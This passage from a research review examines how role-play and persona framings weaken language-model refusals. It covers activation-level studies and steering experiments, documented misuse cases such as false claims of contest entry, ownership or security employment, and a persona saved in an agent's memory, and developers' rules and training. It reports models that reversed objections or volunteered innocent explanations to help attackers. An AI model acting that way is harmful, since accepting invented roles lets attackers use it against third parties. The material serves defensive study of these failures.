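| Score | (12 + 7.5) / 25 = 0.78 | (3 + 0) / 25 = 0.12 |

The framing shifts every average in this example. At the request, it shifts the harmful and harmless averages by similar amounts, so most of the difference between them remains. Where the answer begins, the two averages are nearly the same.

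A contrast's score can fall when the contrast gets shorter, changes direction, or does both. Where the answer begins, δ is one fifth as long as r and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so the score is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If δ were (−4, 3) instead, it would be as long as r but at right angles to it, and the score would be (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

The next table shows the real scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers the three models that still refused some requests inside the framing.

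| Model | At the request: refusal lost | At the request: refusal kept | Where the answer begins: refusal lost | Where the answer begins: refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

When role-play removed a refusal, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 where the answer begins. The model still represents the harm, but this representation no longer drives refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between the representation and refusal the safety relay, and its weakening *safety-relay attenuation*. They found the same pattern with program-generated role-play prompts and on HarmBench, where scores were somewhat higher.

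The scores at the request are high partly because these models process text from left to right, so words after the request cannot change the activations there. Part of each framing came after the request and could not have weakened the contrast at that point. The comparison between lost and kept refusals is more informative. The two groups have similar scores at the request, but where the answer begins, the score is two to three times as high when the model still refuses. Even that score is far below 1, so a model can evidently still refuse when the contrast is much weaker.

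Because some framings left very few refusals to compare, the researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a common reference for r. The gap remained, and most of it came from the contrast shrinking. The contrast had shrunk more when the refusal was lost in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and framing that allowed a comparison, but it had turned further in only 13. The difference in system messages that complicated the refusal counts did not affect Gemma, so it cannot explain Gemma's result.

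To test whether the weaker contrast causes the lost refusals, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part back where the answer begins, without changing the prompt. With the best settings, refusals returned in up to 100% of cases. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the settings on the same requests they used for the test. The repair also worked unevenly, raising refusals in Qwen3-14B by 99.2 points under one framing and by 0.2 under another.

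A related experiment used separate test requests and reversed the internal effect of one part of the framing. The models then refused more harmful requests, but refusals of harmless ones also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Activations at this point clearly influence refusal, but the edit did not restore the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers looked for the responsible components in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Resetting three of them to the state they had without one part of the framing cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. The researchers suspected that these heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it, but the effect changed when they reworded the instructions. They also could not establish that the heads work through the contrast that the relay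 score measures. The loss of this contrast and the loss of refusal occur together, and edits at the same point affect both, but how they are connected is still unknown.

Other work supports the view that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions for the two are closely linked in the middle layers and separate most in the late ones, with the same general structure in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds only a weak similarity between the direction for harmfulness and one that separates successful multi-turn attacks from failed ones. Harmful conversations also generally became easier to identify from activations as they went on. In the long adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the models' replies became less safe over time, so a stronger internal signal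 of harm evidently does not ensure a safer reply.

### Restoring refusal by removing a persona

One possible explanation is that the persona determines whether the signal of harm leads to a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 313 harmful prompts. They found a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations, rather than using role-play prompts.

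With the persona added, Llama refused 1.6% of the prompts. Removing the component along the persona direction raised the refusal rate to 96.8%, close to the untouched model's 97.4%. In Qwen, removing it raised the rate from 31.9% to 67.1%, compared with 69.0% for the untouched model.

The 96.8% figure overstates the result, because Zhong and Li removed the persona at the same layer where they had added it, so the removal largely cancelled the addition. A better test is to remove it two layers later, after the model has begun to process it. Llama then refused 85.9% of the prompts, while removing a random direction at that layer left the rate at 1.6%. When the persona was removed four layers after it was added, Llama refused only 49.8%. The persona direction therefore has a specific effect on refusal, and that effect becomes harder to undo as later layers process it.

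Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, after the model has already computed whether to refuse, because strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer did not bring refusals back, while strengthening it in late layers raised Llama's refusal rate to as much as 65.5%. But they had injected the persona well past the middle of the network, where it could not affect the earlier layers, so the experiment could hardly have detected an early effect. A role in an ordinary prompt is present from the first layer and might act much sooner.

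The researchers also defined the compliant persona partly as the opposite of withholding information, so the definition itself creates some connection with refusal. Losing refusal did not always lead to harmful compliance. With the persona added, 56.2% of Llama's responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and these were typically incoherent or off topic.

The compliant persona's direction was nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. A model could therefore become more compliant while its position on that axis hardly changed. Anyone who monitors only the distance from the Assistant could miss the increase in compliance.

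In the safety-relay study, the persona played a smaller part. Reversing its internal effect while keeping the rest of the framing cut harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models. But "persona" means different things in the two studies. Chowdhury and colleagues examined a role description in a prompt, while Zhong and Li isolated a general tendency to comply. A role description might contain little of that tendency, and other instructions in the framing might contain more.

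### Are persona and refusal opposed?

Zhong and Li measured a cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and they describe the directions as approximately independent. If a persona suppressed refusal simply by cancelling it, the directions would be opposite and the similarity would be close to −1.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026), Bosco and Srinivasan reached a different result. They compared transformers, the usual design for language models, with designs that keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Their persona direction is the change in activations when a role-play framing surrounds a harmful request. In transformers, they measured it in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In the other designs, they used a layer's output before that addition.

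| Study | Model | Design | Cosine of persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | −0.18 |
| Zhong and Li | Qwen2.5-7B | transformer | −0.28 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | +0.65 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mistral-7B | transformer | +0.74 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba-7B | state-space model | −0.30 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon3-Mamba-7B | state-space model | −0.30 |
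| Bosco and Srinivasan | RWKV-6 | recurrent model | −0.49 |

Part of the disagreement is only about wording. Zhong and Li call −0.28 approximately independent, while Bosco and Srinivasan call −0.30 opposed. "Weakly opposed" would describe both values, because they are far from −1 but much larger in magnitude than the 0.05 or less that Zhong and Li found when they compared their directions with a random one.

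The two values for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.18 and +0.65, conflict, probably largely because the studies define persona differently. Zhong and Li compared a forthcoming model with an evasive one. Bosco and Srinivasan added jailbreak text to a harmful request, which may contain wording that the model associates with harm. That would tilt the persona direction towards refusal even though the jailbreak often succeeds. Neither study tested this explanation.

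The result also depends on where the measurement is taken. When Bosco and Srinivasan measured the output of attention in the two transformers, before it joined the residual stream, the cosine for the same role-play attack was +0.08 in Llama and −0.11 in Mistral. The strong alignment between persona and refusal in transformers therefore applies to the residual stream, not to the whole model. Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts earlier work, which used a single direction to control refusal, with work that found several independent directions, and treats the question as open.

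Bosco and Srinivasan also tried to strengthen refusal. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, the system added the refusal direction to the activations throughout the answer. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded on Falcon-Mamba.

| Kind of attack | No intervention | Refusal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating how the answer begins | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
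| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

Strengthening refusal worked least well against persona role-play. With the intervention, 169 of 200 role-play responses opened with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, but some of them then complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the character description still in the prompt leads the model back to complying as it writes. In Mistral, the same intervention raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

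Suppressing the persona direction alone barely helped in Falcon-Mamba, where attacks still succeeded 79.5% of the time. Combining both interventions reduced the rate to 17.5%, but this did not work in RWKV-6 or in a model that mixes the two designs. In Zhong and Li's experiment, by contrast, removing the persona was enough to bring refusals back. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an added persona is a poor substitute for a role-play prompt. The researchers could directly remove the persona they had added, whereas a prompt stays in the conversation and can affect every new token.

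The intervention is more useful as an experiment than as a defence. It did no better than a much simpler system that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a prompt.

### From open models to larger ones

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because researchers outside the companies cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models. Open models can still show that a failure is possible. In several model families, a request could be identified as harmful from the model's activations even while the model complied with it. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model will refuse every request it can internally identify as harmful.

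Some evidence suggests that larger models show similar patterns. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their measurements on Llama-3.1-70B with one framing. When the framing turned a refusal into harmful compliance, the score was 0.741 at the request and 0.067 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.174. The difference between the request and the start of the answer is about as large as in the small models, although these figures average over all layers and not just the late ones. The way harm is represented also doesn't seem to be specific to one model design. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a harm detector on Llama's activations, rotated them to line up with Falcon-Mamba's, and found that the detector worked there almost as well as one trained on Falcon-Mamba itself.

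The effect on behaviour may well be smaller in larger models. Under the same framing, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 64.8% of requests, while the 8-billion-parameter version refused 8.5%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in training as well as size. But the comparison shows why the relay scores cannot predict how often a larger model will give harmful help.

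When Chowdhury and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-14B, the pattern in the scores remained, and the model still gave harmful help with about nine in ten framed requests. But they measured the activations before the reasoning began, so they would have missed any change during it. A newer model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it could restore or lose the link to refusal in that time.

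The locations are even less likely to carry over to other models. The layers where the persona could be removed differed somewhat between Llama and Qwen, and the three attention heads have been identified in only one model. Developers of commercial models could settle much of this, because the safety-relay measurement needs only paired requests and access to activations. For a reasoning model, they would need to measure the score at several points in the reasoning as well as at the start of the final answer.

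## Role framings in documented misuse

Researchers wrote most of the prompts discussed so far. Since late 2025, companies that run language models or investigate attacks have also described what real attackers told the models. Attackers claimed to be students, contestants, employees of security firms or owners of the systems they were attacking, and some told the model to act as a security expert. Few of the published cases involve an unrestricted character like DAN.

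Such roles are plausible because legitimate security work often resembles an attack. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, contestants in capture-the-flag competitions attack systems the organisers built for them, and bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws.

### Contestants, students and employees

The November 2025 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series by Google's threat intelligence group, describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer, but after the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, it gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker then used the same pretext for many other requests, including some about phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access).

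This is one of the clearer cases because Gemini refused before the attacker claimed to be a contestant. But the attacker also reworded the request, and some refused requests succeed on a second attempt anyway. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant, so Gemini's error was treating the attacker as one.

An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros (also known as MuddyWater), also had requests refused while researching malware. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google does not say which of these pretexts, if any, changed Gemini's answers. The group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this helped Google disrupt its campaign.

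Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

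Anthropic calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part in the campaign. The operators' false claim about their employer worked long enough for them to launch it, although their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. But they also hid the wider purpose of the work from Claude, which helped make the requests look legitimate. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with the same requests made without the claim.

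### Security experts and reviewers

Other attackers gave the role to the model. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and invented a scenario about security research. The group used Gemini to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against specific targets in the United States. Google's account implies that Gemini helped, but does not establish that it would have refused without the role.

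In May, according to the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in compiled software to get help finding flaws in routers and other embedded devices. Google refers to "persona-driven jailbreaking attempts" but does not report whether Gemini complied.

These attackers may have chosen expert roles because, like other users, they expected better answers. In the studies of ordinary technical questions, expert roles made open answers deeper but not reliably more accurate. Google also described attackers who experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, which the model could consult while examining code. Google considers this more sophisticated than assigning a persona. That seems right, because the collection gives the model information that a job title does not.

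A persona can also be unnecessary. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a prompt with a harmless persona and instructions to work out where items appear on the phone's screen. Google says the persona is there to get past safety filters. But the task looks harmless to a model that does not know what the program is for, so Gemini might well have answered without the persona.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in China who used both kinds of role. The user claimed to represent a manufacturer in the US defence sector while working on an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the Chinese navy. The user also had Claude review each draft of a proposal as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. The false identity may have made the project look acceptable, but the reviewer role served only to improve the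 writing. In another case, a group in Yemen developing guided weapons ran separate copies of Claude as programmer, researcher and reviewer. Counting every role in an attacker's prompts as an attempted jailbreak would therefore exaggerate how often attackers use roles for that purpose.

### Claims found in attackers' own logs

The role framings described so far come from Google's reports on Gemini and Anthropic's reports on Claude. In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, published an analysis that covered several companies' coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It drew on logs and settings that attackers had left on computers running such tools. The attackers seldom needed an elaborate framing. In many cases, the model went ahead after they claimed to own a system or to have permission, or described the work as a competition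 or a bug bounty.

The table shows six of the cases.

| Role or claim | Work requested | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Owner testing the defences of a home network | Tools for flooding a target with traffic | Built a basic version, then resisted as the real use became clear |
| Owner of an old customer list | Mass email to tens of millions of addresses | Objected, then withdrew its objection |
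| Competition contestant | Free use of paid AI services and access to live camera feeds | Carried out most of the work |
| Bug bounty hunter with little experience | A search for flaws in companies' systems | Often demanded proof, but sometimes continued when the user repeated the claim |
| Tester who claimed to own a site or server | Password guessing and other active attacks | Refused some requests and carried out others |
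| Criminal hacker, as a persona for the model | Attacks on apps inside the messaging service Telegram | Refused, after which the user switched to a model without safeguards |

In the first case, the model refused too late. It asked about the target, accepted the user's explanation and wrote the tools. Later it emerged that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which apparently belonged to other people. The model then pushed back repeatedly, while the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines and the traffic was simulated. Counting refusals would make this conversation look fairly safe, although the model had already delivered the basic tool.

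In the mass email case, the model at first correctly pointed out that the recipients had never signed up with the sender and that the messages came close to phishing. When the user claimed that the addresses belonged to people who had once joined the user's own site, the model reversed its assessment. It even suggested an innocent explanation, which the user had not offered, for why the names of the data files referred to other companies. Talos found that the files contradicted this explanation. Jones and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their tests, where models often explained their actions with a defensive purpose that nobody had stated.

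Models usually cannot verify who a user is, but they can sometimes find evidence against a user's claim in the material they are working on. In the email case, the model could have checked the user's claim to be a contestant against the files. The targets appeared to be live commercial services, whereas competition organisers normally provide systems for contestants to attack.

Models did not accept every claim. When the inexperienced bug bounty hunter asked for a test of one company's systems, the model asked for the programme's web page or a written agreement. It made a similar demand of the tester who claimed to own various sites before it would try an exploit on a live website, and it declined to make a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a brief statement of ownership preceded active attacks. Because the requests differed, it is unclear from the logs whether the model judged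 the claims inconsistently or treated some of the work as less dangerous.

The criminal hacker persona most clearly failed to get the model's help. It involved openly illegal work, while the other roles gave the model a legitimate reason to help. This difference may explain the refusal, but one case does not establish that respectable roles work better than criminal ones.

### Roles saved in memory and settings

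Most of these users made their claims during a conversation. A Russian-speaking fraudster whose files Talos recovered instead saved one in the model's memory, so it applied to every later session. The note described the user as a penetration tester and all targets as approved. The user was building a chatbot to cheat people out of money, mainly cryptocurrency. Talos considers saving a claim in memory a more durable way to weaken safeguards than arguing in each conversation, and reports that some attempts of this kind succeeded.

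A saved claim is no better evidence than a typed one, because the same person wrote it. But a model that reads it at the start of each session may mistake it for an established fact. The claim can also influence many of an agent's actions when the agent works for hours without supervision.

Attackers are relying more on agents. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarised the main finding of the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) as a shift from basic prompting to more autonomous use in live operations. By November, another edition of the tracker (2026) described attackers who deployed frameworks of several cooperating agents. Anthropic found that influence operations increasingly kept their instructions in memory files instead of individual prompts. Safety tests that put a false claim only in the user's latest message could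 miss this kind of misuse.

### Limits of incident evidence

All these cases involve people who were careless or whom a company detected. More careful attackers may use different roles, or none. The recovered files are also incomplete. For one operation that stole passwords and access keys, Talos found the attacker's settings and tools but no conversations, so nobody can tell what the model refused.

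Documented cases of misuse can make false claims look more or less successful than they are. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little evidence, so failed claims are undercounted. But refusals can also draw a company's attention to an account, so they may be more common in companies' own reports than in undetected misuse.

A claim can also appear in nearly every successful case without having any effect. Suppose 1,000 attackers ask a model for help. Of these, 900 claim to have permission and 100 do not, and the model helps 30% of each group:

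helped after a claim: 900 × 0.30 = 270

helped without a claim: 100 × 0.30 = 30

Investigators who study only the 300 successful attackers will find the claim in 90% of cases, even though it made no difference. To measure its effect, they would also need to know how many of the 700 unsuccessful attackers made the claim.

AI companies have published almost no counts of how often their models refused requests in documented cases of misuse. One exception is the case of an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious, but was less consistent when the user hid the larger purpose. There is no matching figure for requests that came with a false role. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It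 included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it classified the attack techniques, not the roles that users claimed.

The strongest evidence in the published cases that role framings affect compliance comes from conversations in which a model changed its answer after the user introduced one, as in Google's competition case and the mass email case. But the user may also have changed the request or the argument for it. Controlled studies found that claims of authority sometimes increased compliance and sometimes reduced it. A false job title in an attacker's prompt may therefore have caused the model's compliance, contributed to it or made no difference.

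Some of the claims may also have been true. Talos says it is hard to tell whether people doing security testing had real clients or invented them to persuade the model. One bug bounty hunter's files listed a real programme's permitted targets and payments, and the model produced more than 40 organised findings for what appeared to be legitimate research. The tester who claimed to own several sites also supplied a report attributed to a security company, which Talos counts as some evidence of legitimate work. Some apparent safety failures may therefore be reasonable answers to honest users.

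The publishers also have commercial interests. Cisco sells security products, and Google and Anthropic sell the models they write about. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarises the company's threat research and promotes its AI defence product. These companies benefit when customers see a serious threat, and model developers also benefit from appearing to have it under control. These interests don't justify dismissing the cases, especially when a company admits that its own model carried out an attack, but they are a reason to give specific events more weight than general conclusions. For example, Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little when they engaged, but its own cases include refusals that stopped particular requests or led the user to switch to another model.

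The cases are also unusual, and some are already dated. Anthropic chose its September examples because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. Its cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases provide little evidence of how those models would respond to the same claims.

### What novices and skilled operators gained

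Talos concludes that an attacker's skill largely determines what they can achieve with a model. The person who built the traffic-flooding tools knew little about programming and got the project started with a false claim. The model produced working code, but the user couldn't fix its faults alone and had to keep asking for help, which the model became less and less likely to give.

The mass email operator knew the business well but had limited programming skill. The model built and ran a large system, although a check that email providers use to verify senders failed throughout the recorded period. Many later sessions went into repairing faults the model had introduced. The operator understood email well enough to notice implausible delivery figures, which a complete beginner might have believed.

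Experienced attackers could hand over much more of the work. One group in the Talos analysis built a system of specialised agents that broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without anyone directing each step. The state-sponsored group in Anthropic's 2025 case also broke into real targets, but Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which takes skill and time.

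Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. Anthropic describes a lone political activist who targeted 42 organisations and gained internal access to at least 14. This case shows what AI assistance can add, but Anthropic does not attribute the activist's success to a false role, so it is not evidence of the effect of role framing.

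Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between technical skill and the rest of their risk score, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. This is compatible with Talos's findings because the two measured different things. The risk score combines the threat an attacker poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Talos looked at how well attackers' tools worked and whether the attackers could improve them. A novice can therefore score high for asking a model to do something dangerous and still end up with a tool that barely works.

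## Rules and training that keep a model's judgment inside a role

In Google's competition case and the mass email case from the Talos logs, a model complied after the user supplied a role or claim that was easy to invent. Developers cannot train a model to detect every false role, so they decide in advance how much a role may change the model's behavior, write those decisions down, and train the model to apply them. In some experiments, researchers also hold a model's activations near the Assistant persona. These methods can still allow role-play, because a model can speak as a pirate or a senior engineer while using the Assistant's judgment about what to reveal.

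### Instructions ranked by their source

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones (OpenAI, 2025). The last column below lists what each level implies for a role.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Consequence for a role |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | No role can lift these rules |
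| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Rules can vary with the product or the user's age, but developers and users cannot override them |
| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model | Can give the model a name, a job and limits |
| User | The person in the conversation | Can assign a role within the developer's limits |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | A role can override them by implication |
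| None | Earlier assistant messages, tool results, quoted text | Instructions found here don't count unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but it doesn't override root rules, even if breaking one would suit the character. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level text change how it interprets higher-level rules. This covers commands to ignore earlier instructions, moral appeals and attempts to draw the model into a different persona.

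The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change that label. If a user types "I am the developer of this app", it is still labeled as a user message. Ranking instructions by source helps less with a claim such as "I am a nurse", which contains no instruction, so the model has to weigh it as evidence.

The bottom row matters for staged dialogues because in that row, "assistant" messages have no authority, even if a developer wrote them. An invented turn in which the Assistant agreed to something should therefore have no authority as an instruction. The models that Yang and colleagues tested fell short of this standard, because such turns changed how often they answered.

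On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

Some of the additions affect role-play framings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A model that uses memory well spares an honest user from restating their job in every session, but it would also carry forward a false claim like the one the fraudster in the Talos logs had saved.

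Another new rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This could have helped in the Talos case, where a user insisted that the devices were virtual machines and the traffic was simulated. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, which matters in that case because flooding a target with traffic was the tool's purpose, not a side effect. The exception for explicit instructions could also weaken the rule if it extends to users. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

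### Anthropic's actor

OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command. In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, it says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. Anthropic relies more on the model's character. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

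The two documents still agree on much about roles. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and colleagues, asks Claude to trust the company that deploys it roughly as an employee trusts a reasonable employer, and to trust users roughly as it would trust an adult member of the public. The company's instructions therefore usually prevail, as they do under OpenAI's ranking. A company can give Claude another name and personality or confine it to one subject, but it cannot turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it serves. Claude also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

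Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an actor whose values stay the same across roles. The honesty rules they give Claude apply to sincere statements, so Claude isn't lying when a character in a story tells a lie. Claude should break character if someone is using the role-play to get around its values or if the role-play seems to be harming the user.

Anthropic's guidance addresses professional claims more directly than OpenAI's ranking does. Claude can be more forthcoming about maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people also pose as doctors to get such answers. It should scrutinize requests to relax its caution more than requests to be more careful. For example, if a user of a children's homework app claims to be a teacher, Claude can agree to use milder language, but it needs better evidence for the claim before dropping the app's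 content limits.

This leaves more to the model's judgment than a ranking does. A fixed ranking is easier to test and predict, but it can't determine how convincing a message from a self-described doctor is. A model that weighs the evidence can respond to details the rules did not foresee, but a skilled liar can mislead it with convincing details.

### One response for everyone who sends a message

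When Claude cannot verify a claim, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, then choose the response that works best for the whole group. So many people write to Claude that its choice resembles a policy more than a single decision. For some dangerous tasks, the right policy is to refuse even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Claude should answer other requests even if most senders intend harm, because the answer does little damage.

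The value of a response is then a sum over the groups of senders:

value(response) = Σ (number of people in the group × benefit or harm per person)

Suppose 1,000 people write: "This is my old laptop and I have forgotten the password. How do I get my photos off it?" Most of them own the laptop, but a few want to look through someone else's. The table uses invented values for three possible responses.

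| Response | Value per owner | Value per intruder | 980 owners, 20 intruders | 950 owners, 50 intruders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps | +1 | −20 | 580 | −50 |
| General explanation and advice to take proof of purchase to a repair shop | +0.6 | −2 | 548 | 470 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full answer is best with 20 intruders but does more harm than good with 50, and a model that could only answer fully or refuse would then have to refuse. The model can avoid that choice by giving the general explanation, because the repair shop can check who owns the laptop. The 950 owners still get a less useful answer because of the 50 intruders.

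Adding a claim to the message changes the group of people who send it. As in the router example, the claim justifies a fuller answer only if honest people make up a larger share of those who send the message with the claim than of those who send it without.

The model has to guess the mix of people who might send a given message, and developers have published little that could be used to check its guesses. The method is also weaker when the harm comes from a series of messages. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 hid its wider purpose from Claude. Most people who send any one such request may well be honest, so a model that considers each message alone could approve every step.

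### Training a model to apply the rules

A published rule affects a model only if training makes the model follow it. To teach a ranking of instructions, developers create examples in which higher- and lower-ranked instructions agree and examples in which they conflict. For an example of agreement, they split up a request with several parts, such as one for a soup recipe in Spanish of no more than 100 words. They put the Spanish requirement in the system prompt and the rest in the user's message, then train the model to give the reply it would have given to the complete request.

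In an example of conflict, the system prompt might limit the model to questions about cooking while the user claims to be the developer and asks for help with a tax return. The model is trained to reply as if the user had never tried to change the limit, or to explain briefly that it can only help with cooking. It needs both kinds of example because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to reject any role a user assigns, much as Xue and colleagues' model learned to refuse harmless database questions.

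This training works best when two instructions visibly conflict. A request for a story may conflict with nothing in the system prompt, so the model has to know the underlying safety policy. OpenAI teaches such policies with a method it calls deliberative alignment. The steps are:

1. Give a model a request together with the relevant policy, and have it reason about the policy before it answers.
2. Have a second model, which also has the policy, score the results, and keep the good ones.
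3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a judge that can read the policy rewards answers that follow it.

Reasoning can help a model notice that a question is about the real world rather than the story. Suppose a model is playing a ship's doctor, and the user asks the doctor how many seasickness tablets to take on a real ferry the next morning. The model can reason that the user will be taking real tablets, then give the dose on the packet and suggest asking a pharmacist. But reasoning does not always work, as Meincke and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Chowdhury and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B showed.

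Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5, sets the reward for an answer by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety. This works well for fiction. Suppose a user wants a scene in which a locksmith opens an old safe. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene that doubles as working instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
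| A tense scene that shows the locksmith's skill but no usable method | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| A refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the model writes the scene but leaves out usable detail, a novelist loses little, because readers want the tension and not the instructions, while someone only pretending to write a novel doesn't get what they came for. The model therefore doesn't have to decide whether the user is really a novelist. This approach is less useful in technical work, where the exact steps are often what makes an answer helpful. It also depends on a judge that can recognise usable detail inside a story.

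The 2026 system cards, which developers publish alongside their models, do not show steady progress from this training. OpenAI's newer model refused far more cybersecurity jailbreaks than its predecessor, but Anthropic's experts found Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 somewhat easier to sway than Mythos 5. Neither result measures the effect of role-play separately.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their makers' published rules in general. It turned each statement in the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 20 test prompts and had a model from the same company judge the replies. Anthropic's model followed its rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The test deliberately included prompts that made compliance difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models break the rules in everyday use. The models and rules are also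 old, and Anthropic's rules were its 2023 constitution.

Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. Under one OpenAI statement, the model was supposed to help prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. Rules about roles seem likely to cause similar trouble, because phrases such as "good evidence" and "plausible context" can be read in different ways. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own set of tests for adherence to the Model Spec in March.

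### A careful character as a defence

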